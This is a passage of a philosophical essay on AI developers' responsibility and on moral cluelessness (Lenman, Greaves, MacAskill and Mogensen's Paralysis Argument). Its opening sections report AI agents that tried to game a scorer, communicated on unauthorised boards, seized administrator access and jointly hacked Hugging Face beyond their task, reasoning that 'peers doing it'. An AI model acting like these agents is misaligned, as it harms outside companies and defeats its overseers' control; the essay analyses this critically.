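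Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for ways to cheat. They believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they hoped to learn more about it at Hugging Face. METR had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and most agents had several. The classifiers found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, 66 in getting computers or passwords that they could share, and 21 in helping their fellow agents. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

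The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in answers they had worked out within hours.

The agents understood the rules. One wrote that "The user only authorizes target server", and not Hugging Face's systems. Another, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), noted that attacking an outside company went beyond its task and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." AI companies make much the same argument about one another. Only a handful of the agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

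Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans, although they tried hard to fool the scorer. At least one agent refused to join the attack because it judged the attack malicious. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* asked for that agent's name so that people could honour it.

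If the agents had been people, we would say they acted deliberately. They knew the target was a real company and that they had no permission, and because one agent refused, it is harder to say the others had no choice. Someone applying Hart and Honoré's rule could conclude that the agents broke the causal chain and that OpenAI had only given them an opportunity.

That is hard to accept. OpenAI trained the agents, told them to hack something, let some of them run for days and gave them a test that many could not pass honestly. The agents' ability to write about ethics doesn't prove that they cared about it, and METR found that ethical hesitation very rarely limited what they did. Even if they were agents in the full sense, OpenAI would be in the decorator's position, because the point of isolating hackers is to stop them from attacking other people. Others may share the responsibility, including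 the designers of the flawed test, but that does not reduce OpenAI's.

### Was the attack foreseeable?

Whether OpenAI deserves blame depends largely on what it could have foreseen. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. But it had earlier warnings. According to METR, which relied partly on OpenAI's own statements, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. In late June they gained administrator access to an internal system. On 4 July their activity caused an outage, and OpenAI paused some evaluations while it investigated and worked on the weakness. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were sending each other messages again. OpenAI's technical report also describes reward hacking, or getting a high score in a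 way the designers didn't intend, as a common problem in training and evaluations.

OpenAI therefore had good reason to expect that its agents would cheat and communicate. It is less clear that OpenAI should have expected hundreds of them to attack another company together. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators admits that, even after learning of the attack, they were very wrong about five features of it, including its scale. A commenter on LessWrong had long expected AI systems to pursue arbitrary goals ruthlessly, but had not predicted details such as agents persuading others to sacrifice their own chances of success for the group.

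California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says OpenAI's poor security practices made the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. It is using a law against unfair and unlawful business practices (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). California alleges that OpenAI failed to stop the attack, deceived the public about it and obstructed the state's investigation, and that company officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds the allegation that OpenAI *knowingly* ran its tests without adequate safeguards, which would make it reckless and not just careless. The case was less than three weeks old in early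 December, and these are allegations, not a court's findings.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI". The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that "every major AI lab" faces the same problem. If so, California may be treating OpenAI unfairly. But the argument also makes it harder to deny that the attack was foreseeable, because a laboratory should expect a problem that every laboratory has.

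Whether anyone at OpenAI deserves moral blame depends on what particular people knew, or should have found out, before they approved the restart, and on how much harm they had reason to fear. A victory for California would not settle this. In negligence cases, courts generally ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, even if not the exact way it came about. But California is suing under a different law, and a court could find that OpenAI misled the public without deciding what the company should have foreseen. The law also sometimes makes companies pay for harm that nobody could have foreseen.

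METR's investigation can't settle that either, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded whether the safeguards were effective, and nearly all its evidence dates from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, which led one LessWrong commenter to deny that it was independent. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

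The people who approved the restart were about to set thousands of agents to practise hacking, days after agents had got past the company's own restrictions. That gave them reason enough to make sure the agents could not reach anyone else's computers, even though a message board with 1,200 members was hardly predictable.

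## Should effects that nobody can predict count in the decision?

Suppose an engineer works late to clean up after an attack like the one on Hugging Face. If she and her partner conceive a child that night, it will almost certainly be a different child from the one they would otherwise have had, because even a tiny delay changes which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. As that child grows up, they will delay other people in turn, for example in traffic, and so change who is born in the next generation. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted these effects, but over the centuries they may matter far more than the break-in.

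MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act has probably changed who is conceived once it has slightly altered a total of 700,000 days in other people's lives. One drive to the supermarket may not reach that total, but a chatbot with 100 million daily users reaches it in about ten minutes. They add that the average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and that about three in every thousand accidents are fatal. So if an act replaces a thousand future motorists with a thousand others, it will lead to about ten fatal accidents and prevent about ten others.

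James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) objects to consequentialism on the grounds that most important acts change who is born, so the effects we can foresee are a tiny part of the total. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly ever know which act is right. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* (2009) illustrates his argument with the Holocaust, which changed who was born across much of the world. Nobody knows whether those people's descendants will do more good than the descendants of the people who would have lived instead. A consequentialist would therefore have to conclude that we can't tell whether Hitler acted wrongly. We obviously can, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

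MacAskill and Mogensen quote his advice about unforeseeable effects: "the agent should ordinarily simply not regard them as of moral concern". He thinks we should attend to more local projects and treat each other with respect. An AI company could easily accept this advice, because it would then have far fewer effects to consider.

### Why unknown effects can balance

Some consequentialists, including G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart, hoped that the effects of an act fade with time. Greaves replies in *Cluelessness* that they are more likely to grow, because each changed birth changes others. Good and bad effects partly cancel out, but rarely completely. If an act has 100 unpredictable effects, each equally likely to save or cost one life, the net result will typically be about 10 lives saved or lost. With a million such effects, it will be about 1,000. A small good deed, such as helping an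 old lady across the road, therefore has only about an even chance of turning out for the best.

A consequentialist could also count fewer things as consequences. If other people's free choices break the causal chain, as Hart and Honoré thought, most of an act's distant effects are not its consequences. The MIT notes suggest that this may depart too far from the spirit of consequentialism. Our reasons to feed starving people don't seem to depend on whether a corrupt government or a drought caused the famine.

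Greaves's better answer is to judge acts by their *expected* consequences. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it is just as plausible that leaving her at the kerb would. Suppose that helping her is worth 1, that the dictator would do 1,000,000 worth of harm, and that the chance of the dictator is one in a thousand whatever you do. The expected loss from the dictator is then 1,000 either way, so helping her is still better by 1. In such cases, which Greaves calls *simple cluelessness*, you know which choice to make even though you have almost no idea which will turn out better. Similarly, nobody had any reason to expect the Holocaust's unforeseeable effects to be good, so the foreseeable murder of millions is enough to make it wrong.

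Lenman rejects this reasoning because it relies on the *principle of indifference*, according to which we should think two possibilities equally likely if we have no more evidence for one than for the other. The principle can contradict itself. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that its cover is a single colour. You have no evidence about whether it is red, so the chance of red seems one half. But you also have no evidence favouring red over blue, green or yellow, so the chance seems much lower. Greaves grants that the unrestricted principle is false but thinks some narrower version must be true. We rightly give even odds on a coin we know nothing about, and the statistics behind medical trials often start from a similar assumption. Nobody has yet stated the correct version, but the two stories about the dictator match so exactly that it would be strange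 to favour either.

A more recent essay, also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that Lenman's conclusion would not follow even if unknown effects did leave us without guidance. Whether something matters is a separate question from whether we can keep track of it, and the fact that nobody foresaw a distant death seems a poor reason to deny that it matters.

The dictator cancels out only because the calculation gives harms and benefits equal weight. If a death you cause counts for more than a life you save, the unknown effects no longer balance. MacAskill and Mogensen's Paralysis Argument starts from this imbalance.

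### When the reasons do not match

Greaves thinks there is a more serious problem, *complex cluelessness*, in which three things are true:

1. We have specific reasons to think that one option's long-term effects would be much better.
2. We also have specific reasons to think that they would be much worse.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is giving money to a charity that distributes bed nets to prevent malaria. The nets save children's lives, which also affects the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, but they don't mirror each other as the two stories about the dictator do, so nothing justifies treating them as equally strong.

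*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) puts invented numbers on a similar choice between bed nets and a charity that grants wishes to very ill children. Saving a child from malaria is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. The future is worth −100 if the world uses up its resources and 50 if it doesn't.

| Donation | Resources run out | Resources last |
|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 10 − 100 = −90 | 10 + 50 = 60 |
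| Wishes | 1 − 100 = −99 | 1 + 50 = 51 |

If the chance that resources run out is 30 percent with either donation, the bed nets have an expected value of 15 and the wishes 6. The difference is 9, the same as if we had ignored the future. But if the extra population could raise the chance to anything between 30 and 80 percent, the expected value of the bed nets could be as low as −60. They are the better choice only if the chance is below 36 percent, and the donor has no idea whether it is.

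*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. Greaves notes that ordinary choices, such as whether to have children or give up caffeine, also involve conflicting reasons that nobody knows how to weigh. Most people make these choices without much distress. Perhaps donors should approach their decisions the same way, although a bad decision about superintelligence is harder to reverse than one about caffeine.

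### Where does the foreseeable end?

Lenman's advice to disregard unforeseeable effects requires a way to tell which effects are foreseeable. A harm doesn't have to be certain to be foreseeable. Otherwise, the advice would allow anyone to play Russian roulette on a stranger. The obvious standard is to call a harm foreseeable if it is probable enough.

MacAskill and Mogensen designed Button, the case in which a button that might kill one person turns out to threaten a million, to show that no single probability can be the threshold below which any harm may be ignored. Suppose you may ignore any harm with a chance below one in a million. At that chance, a single death amounts to a millionth of an expected death, while the extinction of eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. To keep expected deaths as low for extinction as for a single death, the threshold for extinction would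 have to be about one in eight quadrillion.

The threshold therefore has to fall as the harm gets worse. But someone who lowers it this way is weighing each harm by its probability, as Lazar's decision theory does, so there is no separate class of unforeseeable harms that they can ignore.

Button differs from the story of the dictator because pressing the button makes the deaths more likely. If leaving it alone carried the same chance of killing the same million people, the danger would give you no reason to choose one over the other. Greaves accordingly counts even extremely unlikely effects as foreseeable if the choice changes their probability in a definite way. Lenman is right that we can leave the dictator out of the decision, but the reason is that helping the old lady makes the dictator neither more nor less likely.

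### Route, probability and direction

When people say that nobody can predict what AI will do, they may mean that nobody knows how it would cause harm, how likely harm is, or whether a particular decision makes harm more or less likely.

Ignorance of the route is the weakest excuse. In another of MacAskill and Mogensen's cases, Mystery Box, an illusionist called Fantastico invites you on stage to press a button on a huge sealed box. Inside are millions of mechanisms, and he has no idea what any of them does. He knows only that when they stop, the person in the middle of the front row will be dead. If you press the button, you kill that person, although you could not describe a single step of how it happened. This supports Rao's point that developers can be responsible for a failure without knowing exactly how it would come about. (Fantastico knows what the machine will do, of course, and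 nobody has such knowledge about superintelligence. Someone who can't think of any way for AI to cause extinction has some reason to think it less likely, but no reason to ignore whatever probability remains.)

Many people don't know how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more worried that people will use AI to oppress and kill each other.

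Such disagreements don't always affect what a company should do. Suppose a new feature would save 100,000 lives but add between 0.01 and 1 percentage point to the risk of extinction. That is between 800,000 and 80 million expected deaths, so a consequentialist would reject the feature at either end of the range. If the feature would save 10 million lives instead, the company would need a better estimate. In both cases, everyone agrees that the added risk counts against the feature. But when people don't know whether an act's effect would be good or bad, they can't agree on whether it counts for or against the act.

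### Warnings and pauses that might backfire

People who warned early about AI wanted to make it safer. Their warnings persuaded some researchers to work on safety, but may also have made powerful AI sound exciting and encouraged people to found the companies now racing to build it. The warnings also added to the stories of rebellious machines in the text AI models learn from.

Ben, who argues that it is wrong to build an extinction machine, helps to run LessWrong. His opponent thought that the forum had plausibly sped AI up by drawing attention to its dangers. The opponent believed that the forum's other effects outweighed this, but pointed out that reaching that conclusion required reasoning about consequences. If Ben's rule forbade every act that might bring dangerous AI closer, it might forbid warning people about it. Ben could reply that his rule forbids only building the machine. That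 is a natural limit for a deontologist to set, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to publish a warning.

A sincere warning that AI could kill everyone may attract investors just as well as a cynical one. Cynics think the companies issue these warnings to advertise, because an AI clever enough to kill everyone must also be clever enough to handle paperwork. Alexander answers that the leaders who give the warnings were giving them before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. That is good evidence that they are sincere, but we can learn little from it about the warnings' effects.

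The effect of a pause is even harder to judge. Supporters think it would give safety research time to catch up. Opponents reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, that development would move to less careful countries, and that developers would quickly make up the lost progress once the pause ended, leaving less time to react when AI is most dangerous.

One opponent also put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at only 1 to 2 percent, but the chance that an enforced global pause would lead to tyranny at 30 to 40 percent. A supporter of international regulation answered that treaties have mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a world government. He or she also complained that critics were attacking a brief halt by a few countries, when the actual proposal was to negotiate lasting limits. Some of the disagreement about direction would disappear if both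 sides were discussing the same kind of pause.

Whether the pause does more good than harm depends partly on how likely AI is to cause extinction. Suppose permanent tyranny is a tenth as bad as extinction. A 35 percent chance of it then counts as much as 3.5 percentage points of extinction risk. If AI carries a 2 percent risk of extinction, the pause does more harm than good even if it removes all of that risk. If AI carries a 10 percent risk and the pause removes half of it, the pause does more good than harm. So two people can agree about the political effects of a pause and still disagree about whether it would make the world safer.

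### Choosing without knowing the direction

A company asked to support a pause has to give some answer. *A note against the maximality rule* describes someone who can say only that the probability that a pause would lower the risk is between 45 and 65 percent. Suppose also that the pause would change the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point, up or down, and that a million patients would certainly die because it delayed new medicines. The expected effect of pausing then ranges from 9 million lives lost, if the probability is 45 percent, to 23 million saved, if it is 65 percent. The table shows what different decision rules recommend.

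| Decision rule | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Maximise expected value, with a best estimate of 55 percent | Pause |
| Maximise expected value, with a best estimate of 50 percent | Carry on |
| Rule out an option only if another is better at every probability in the range | Either |
| Choose an option only if its worst case beats the other's best case | Neither |
| Choose the option that could turn out worse by the smaller amount | Pause |
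| Set aside the people for whom the better option is unclear | Carry on |

The usual advice is to settle on the most reasonable probability and maximise expected value. Its defenders can argue that the company has to act as if it believed some probability, so it might as well choose one openly. But the recommended decision changes at about 50.6 percent, and nobody can justify choosing 51 percent over 50. A company with billions of dollars at stake can easily find a reason to prefer the number that suits it.

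**Imprecise probabilities.** Kollin and colleagues think it is more honest to use the whole range of probabilities when there is little evidence, no record of similar cases, and a strong chance that we have overlooked something important. The *maximality rule* permits any option unless another has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. The rule can permit two options without treating them as equally good. If they were equally good, saving one more life would decide the choice, but here the company could save 100,000 of the patients and still be free to choose either option.

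The rule can seem far too permissive. *A note against the maximality rule* objects that a range from 45 to 65 percent favours the pause, yet the rule permits the same options as it would if we knew nothing. The rule also permits staying neutral, even though either supporting or opposing the pause is better at every probability except 50 percent. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, finds the rule plausible but argues that it is in tension with many rankings of good causes that effective altruists have proposed. Greaves considers a stricter rule, which forbids an option if another is better at any probability in the range, but this would forbid both pausing and carrying on. She finds it more promising to say that there is sometimes no fact about whether an option is permissible. This may explain why these decisions feel so uncomfortable, but it gives no guidance on how to make them.

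**Precaution.** The common instinct to avoid the worst outcome doesn't help the company choose, because extinction is possible whether or not it supports a pause. The company could instead compare how much worse each choice might prove than the other. Pausing might lead to 9 million more deaths than carrying on, and carrying on might lead to 23 million more than pausing, so by this rule the company should pause. This recommendation depends entirely on the two ends of the range, which are the hardest numbers to defend. If the range were 35 to 55 percent, the company should carry on. *A note against the maximality rule* mentions a stricter rule, which would choose an option only if the most pessimistic plausible case for it beat the most optimistic case for any alternative, but no option in the example meets that standard.

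Kollin and colleagues propose that we ignore the people for whom we can't tell which option is better, and decide on the basis of everyone else. They call this *bracketing*. In the donation example, it favours the bed nets, because the effect on future generations is unclear and the child with malaria plainly benefits. In the pause example, we can't tell whether a pause would make nearly eight billion people safer, but the delay would certainly kill the million patients, so their interests decide the matter and the company should carry on. It is hard to believe that a danger to everyone should be ignored because we can't tell whether a pause would raise or lower it, when a slightly narrower range, from 51 to 65 percent, would have let it outweigh the patients' interests.

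Bracketing can also rank options in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Someone who followed such a ranking might make a series of trades that left them worse off. Kollin and colleagues answer that a version of bracketing designed for sequences of choices avoids this. They also prefer a variant that starts from the largest groups for whom the better option is clear, because the simpler method can select an option that is worse however things turn out.

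*Bracketing cluelessness* argues that bracketing favours helping people now over trying to shape the far future. In a forum discussion of the paper, one reader doubted that this gives anyone a reason to donate to bed nets instead of AI safety, because many people who care about the far future also think AI may soon kill the children who sleep under the nets. If some safety work clearly lowers that risk, bracketing can't exclude it.

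A company that can't compare the total consequences of its options still has other moral reasons. *Cluelessness*, a summary of the debate, mentions rules against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion. A company can refuse to lie about the danger regardless of how public warnings affect the speed of AI development. But a duty to be honest doesn't settle whether the company should support a pause, and it can keep building AI while being honest about the danger.

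## Does a rule against doing harm forbid almost everything we do?

Deontologists might regard cluelessness as a problem for consequentialists, but MacAskill and Mogensen argue that deontologists are in deeper trouble, because for them unpredictable deaths and rescues don't cancel out. The Paralysis Argument goes roughly like this:

1. Almost anything you do will indirectly kill many people and save about as many others, and you can't predict whom.
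2. The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it, and stronger than the reasons for giving benefits of the same size.
3. If you do as little as possible, about as many people will die, but you will mostly have allowed their deaths.
4. The predictable benefits of an ordinary act are too small to make up the difference.
5. So you should do as little as possible.

MacAskill and Mogensen think this conclusion is absurd and that deontologists should revise any principles that lead to it. The closest thing to a precedent they know of is Jainism, whose most devout followers take extraordinary care not to harm any living thing.

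### The dice and the vial

They illustrate the argument with a case called the Dice of Fortuna. A sealed box contains two enchanted dice with an unknown number of sides. If you shake the box, you get a dollar. If the dice then show less than their average total, somebody's life will be saved, and otherwise somebody will be killed. MacAskill and Mogensen think it clear that a deontologist should leave the box alone, since neither the dollar nor the chance of saving a life makes up for the chance of killing. (The rules slightly favour killing, because an exactly average roll kills. With ordinary six-sided dice, the chance would be 58 percent. But shaking the box seems just as wrong if an average roll does nothing.)

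Driving to the supermarket is like shaking the box, except that you get groceries instead of a dollar. Suppose the trip will eventually cause ten deaths and prevent ten others. Suppose also that a harm you do counts six times as much as a harm you allow or a benefit you give, which is enough to forbid the driver in Rescue from killing one person to save five.

| Option | Ten people die | Ten people live | Total |
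|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the supermarket | 10 × −6 = −60 | +10 | −50 |
| Stay at home | 10 × −1 = −10 | +10 | 0 |

To justify the trip, the groceries would have to be worth as much as fifty lives.

A deontologist could restore the balance by giving extra credit for doing good. If saving ten people yourself counted six times as much as allowing them to be saved, driving would also score 0. MacAskill and Mogensen use a case called Medicine to show that this can't be right. You have the only vial of a drug and can use it to save one person. Somebody else could use it to save five people in a place you aren't allowed to enter. Obviously you should let them have it. But if saving people yourself counted six times as much, saving one would count for 6 and letting five be saved for only 5, so you should keep the vial.

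The argument also applies to acts that do a great deal of predictable good. Someone who saves a child's life is indirectly responsible for everything the child goes on to do, and for the existence and actions of the child's descendants. Even if you sealed yourself in a bomb shelter in Utah to avoid disturbing anyone, you would first disturb people by buying it, traveling there and stocking it with food.

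Nye (2014), in *Chaos and Constraints*, had already reached a similar conclusion from chaos theory, which studies systems where tiny changes can have dramatic results. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz asked whether a butterfly flapping its wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Nye imagines a hermit who does nothing but tend a garden with as little effort as possible. Over a lifetime the hermit will make millions of movements, some of which will almost certainly have dramatic effects, including deaths. Allowing actions whose risk of harm falls below some threshold doesn't help, because the harm from the hermit's whole life is so likely. Doing good works doesn't help either, because someone who gives generously to charity might save hundreds or thousands of people but should expect to kill far more by accident.

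Nye argues that any plausible rule against doing harm would forbid the hermit even from doing what is needed to stay alive. He concludes that there are no such rules. MacAskill and Mogensen regard chaos theory as a distraction, partly because chaotic systems often keep the same overall pattern when the details change. Their argument depends only on the fact that a slight delay can change which child a couple conceives.

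### Long chains and future people

Two possible replies face problems discussed earlier. Lenman's advice to disregard unforeseeable effects fails in Button, and Arms Trader casts doubt on the idea that other people's choices end our responsibility.

Woollard's account of doing harm suggests another reply. She thinks an agent does harm only if every fact in the sequence from the agent's behaviour to the harm is substantial enough. Facts about what is the case normally qualify, but many facts about what is absent don't. A death two centuries from now will depend on a huge number of facts, and some of them will probably be absences that don't qualify. If each fact has a 99 percent chance of qualifying, the chance that all the facts in a sequence of 1,000 qualify is about 1 in 23,000. The shopper could therefore say she has almost certainly not done the harm.

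MacAskill and Mogensen invented Mystery Box to answer this reply. Fantastico's machine has millions of hidden mechanisms, so by the same arithmetic, whoever pressed its button almost certainly didn't kill the person in the front row, which is ridiculous. MacAskill and Mogensen don't say exactly where the reasoning goes wrong. Perhaps the condition on links is mistaken, or we shouldn't infer that a link has probably failed just because there are so many.

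A commenter on Chappell's blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) suggested that a harm should count for less the more indirect it is. This also gives the wrong answer in the box case, because a killing done through a complicated enough machine would count for almost nothing.

The shopper might also appeal to the *non-identity problem*, which Parfit made famous. On the counterfactual account of harm, an act can't harm anyone who would not have existed without it. Since a shopping trip changes who is born, there might soon be nobody left for it to harm. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that many deontologists reject that account, and that most of the victims would have existed anyway. For example, if the trip leads to the birth of a reckless driver, the driver may run over somebody whose existence didn't depend on the trip. They expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone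 the trip affects exists because of it.

### Is sitting still a way of doing nothing?

The third step of the argument assumes that someone who sits still merely allows whatever follows. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett described a case that casts doubt on this. An earthquake knocks you onto somebody's chest, and she will suffocate if you don't move. Staying there seems to be a way of killing her, and you would have to get up even if lying still would save five other people.

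Bennett explained this by considering all the ways an agent could have moved. Some facts about the agent's behaviour, such as the fact that Bob pushed the boulder, rule out most of these movements. Bennett calls these facts *positive*. Others, such as the fact that Bob did not drive his car into the boulder's path, rule out only a few and are *negative*. Whether the agent made something happen or allowed it depends on the least specific fact about the agent's behaviour that would complete an explanation of it. The agent made it happen if that fact is positive and allowed it if the fact is negative.

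Keeping perfectly still rules out almost every other movement, so Bennett counts it as positive. If you sit in your chair all day, the exact future that follows depends on your doing so. On his account you have made that future happen, just as you would have made a different one happen by going shopping. Sitting still would then have no advantage, so there would be no reason to be paralysed.

MacAskill and Mogensen have two doubts about this. One is that a whole future can depend on your sitting still even if no single event in it does. Suppose that sitting still leads to three deaths, and that each of your other options leads to two of the three, with each pair equally common. Each death then happens under two-thirds of your other options, so it doesn't depend on your sitting still, but the combination of all three does. By sitting still, you would make the combination happen but merely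 allow each death. They admit that this idea is hard to grasp.

Bennett's account also seems wrong about stillness in general. In a case called Explosion, Henry is in a sealed room, and if he doesn't move, electric dust will settle and complete a circuit, setting off a bomb that kills Bill. Bennett's account implies that Henry kills Bill by lying there daydreaming, but most people would say he lets Bill die. In Warren Quinn's version, Henry is also holding a net that will catch five falling people only if he keeps it exactly where it is. It seems permissible for Henry to keep still and save the five, which would be surprising if keeping still were a way of killing Bill.

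MacAskill and Mogensen can't say what makes the earthquake case different, so they are not fully confident that their argument recommends stillness. If it doesn't, they suspect it recommends something nearly as bad, such as following every impulse and never making a plan. In the doctoral thesis *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Unruh (2020) also doubts that Bennett's account gives deontologists what they want. If every option does harm, deontologists should presumably choose the one that does the least, and trying to minimise harm over the whole future would be extremely demanding.

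### A life in the service of posterity

MacAskill and Mogensen's own way of avoiding paralysis is also demanding. In the Paralysis Argument, an act's long-term harms outweigh its near-term benefits because the future is so much bigger. But some acts are meant to improve the long-term future, for example by preventing an engineered pandemic that would kill everyone. Their benefits are on the same scale as the harms and may outweigh them.

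MacAskill and Mogensen write that to escape paralysis, "your every motion must be at the service of posterity," so an ordinary shopping trip is still wrong. Consequentialists face similar demands if they think that adding happy lives makes the world better. Bostrom has calculated that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Deontologists often object that consequentialism asks too much of people. If MacAskill and Mogensen are right, deontologists will have to drop this objection, which MacAskill and Mogensen themselves never found convincing.

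MacAskill and Mogensen's solution may not be available to anyone who takes the harm-benefit asymmetry seriously. A critic points out that prolonging humanity's future also prolongs the time in which something terrible could happen, such as suffering far greater than all of history's. If a longer future would be either very good or equally bad, and harms count six times as much as benefits, prolonging it would be justified only if the chance of the bad future were below one in seven. If the bad future's harms were ten times as large as the good future's benefits, the chance would have to be below 1 in 61. Deontologists could instead try to make the future less terrible without making it longer, but they might be forbidden to reduce the risk of extinction, which is MacAskill and Mogensen's main example.

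The same critic compares the Paralysis Argument to *anti-natalism*, the view that it is wrong to have children. David Benatar, its best-known defender, argues that the good things in people's lives don't make up for the harms they suffer by being born. Having a child also has countless unpredictable effects, so if the harm-benefit asymmetry is strong enough to forbid shopping, it should also forbid having children. But most deontologists who have thought carefully about having children think it is permissible. The critic concludes that the asymmetry is probably too weak for the Paralysis Argument to work.

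This shows that deontologists can't both accept the argument and consider it permissible to have children, but it's weak evidence that the argument is wrong. The debate about anti-natalism is mostly about the child's own quality of life, so philosophers who think having children is permissible may never have asked how many strangers the child's descendants will run over, just as they had not asked a similar question about shopping.

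The critic also suggests that the benefits of creating people might vastly exceed the harms, since many people live long and mostly painless lives. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the argument lists a contrary assumption, that we can't presume everyday acts cause significantly more benefit than harm. This seems reasonable for the deaths in the example, because even if happy lives are common, nobody has reason to think that a shopping trip prevents six times as many fatal accidents as it causes.

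### Harms that nobody intends

In *The Paralysis of Deontology?*, Chappell reports David O'Brien's suggestion that deontologists use the doctrine of double effect to avoid forbidding almost everything we do. If constraints apply only to harms that people intend or use as a means, they don't forbid a trip to the supermarket that leads to deaths two centuries later, because the shopper neither intends those deaths nor uses them as a means. Foreseen harms still count against an act when they outweigh its benefits, but here the unpredictable deaths and rescues balance, so the benefit of getting groceries is enough to justify the trip.

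A constraint limited in this way also doesn't forbid the driver in Rescue from driving on. She doesn't want the person on the path to die, and the death doesn't help her reach the beach. Chappell guesses that most deontologists want a rule that covers her case.

Nye gives a starker example of the problem with this restriction. Suppose you can save five people from organ failure either by removing one healthy person's organs or by fetching a drug, which requires driving over four people trapped in the road. A rule that forbids only intended harm rules out the operation but lets you drive over the four, because you don't need them to die. Nye calls it preposterously narcissistic to kill three more people just to avoid intending harm.

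A defender of double effect could answer that killing four to save five is disproportionate, so driving over them is forbidden too. But if foreseen deaths can be justified only by saving *many* more lives, the shopper's trip is again unjustified, since she can foresee that it will kill about as many people as it saves.

Chappell suspects that our deontological intuitions mostly respond to how noticeable a harm is, so we react strongly to a victim we can see or touch and hardly at all to unknown people in the distant future. That would explain why the Paralysis Argument seems absurd, but it doesn't help deontologists, because they would have to admit that their rules about visible victims also rest on how noticeable the harm is.

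### Moving a risk without adding to it

Unruh (2023) explores a different limit on the rule in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*. Under this limit, if an act doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it.

In her thesis, Unruh explains the idea with rocks on a motorway bridge. If Ann puts a rock on the railing and it falls and kills a driver, she has clearly done wrong. Now suppose a loose rock is already there, and Ann swaps it for an identical one. The new rock is just as likely to fall, but if it falls, it will probably do so at a different moment and hit a different car. Ann may then have killed somebody who would have lived, but she hasn't put any driver in greater danger. Unruh thinks shopping is like swapping the rocks, because for anyone alive in 200 years,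 a trip today is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one.

Another of her cases supports the same point, but here the agent has a reason to act. An official is organising an urgent vaccination programme and can use vaccine from either of two stores. Some vials in each store are contaminated and will cause the disease, and there is no time to test them. The official picks the store that involves less paperwork. This affects who will fall ill, but everyone's risk is the same, and the choice seems permissible.

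Unruh thinks the victims can still have claims. Someone who falls ill may be owed compensation, and an official who foresees the illness should take reasonable precautions. A shopper can't take precautions against deaths in the distant future, because any precaution would have unpredictable effects of its own.

MacAskill and Mogensen rejected a similar defence because of the Ambulance case, in which a vehicle that runs people over improves everyone's chances of survival. Unruh replies that we should look at each kind of harm separately. A company whose product raised the risk of one cancer and lowered the risk of another by the same amount would still have a reason not to sell it. Likewise, the ambulance makes people more likely to be run over, even if it also makes them more likely to reach hospital. Shopping, by contrast, doesn't raise the risk of any kind of distant harm.

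This reply depends heavily on how we sort harms into kinds. In the vaccination case, the contaminated vials cause the same disease that the vaccine prevents. An ordinary vaccine might kill by an allergic reaction. If that is a different kind of harm from dying of the disease, Unruh's rule counts against vaccinating, though the benefits may still justify it. If the two are the same kind because both are deaths, then being killed by an ambulance and dying for lack of one seem to be the same kind too.

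The Dice of Fortuna present a similar difficulty. Suppose that everyone is equally likely to be the person killed or the person saved, and that both deaths would be of the same kind. Shaking the box then raises nobody's risk, apart from the slight bias in the rules, so it should be permissible on Unruh's account. Some people will accept this once they notice that nobody's prospects are worse. Others will still feel that you shouldn't roll dice with people's lives for a dollar, and they will need another justification for everyday acts such as going shopping.

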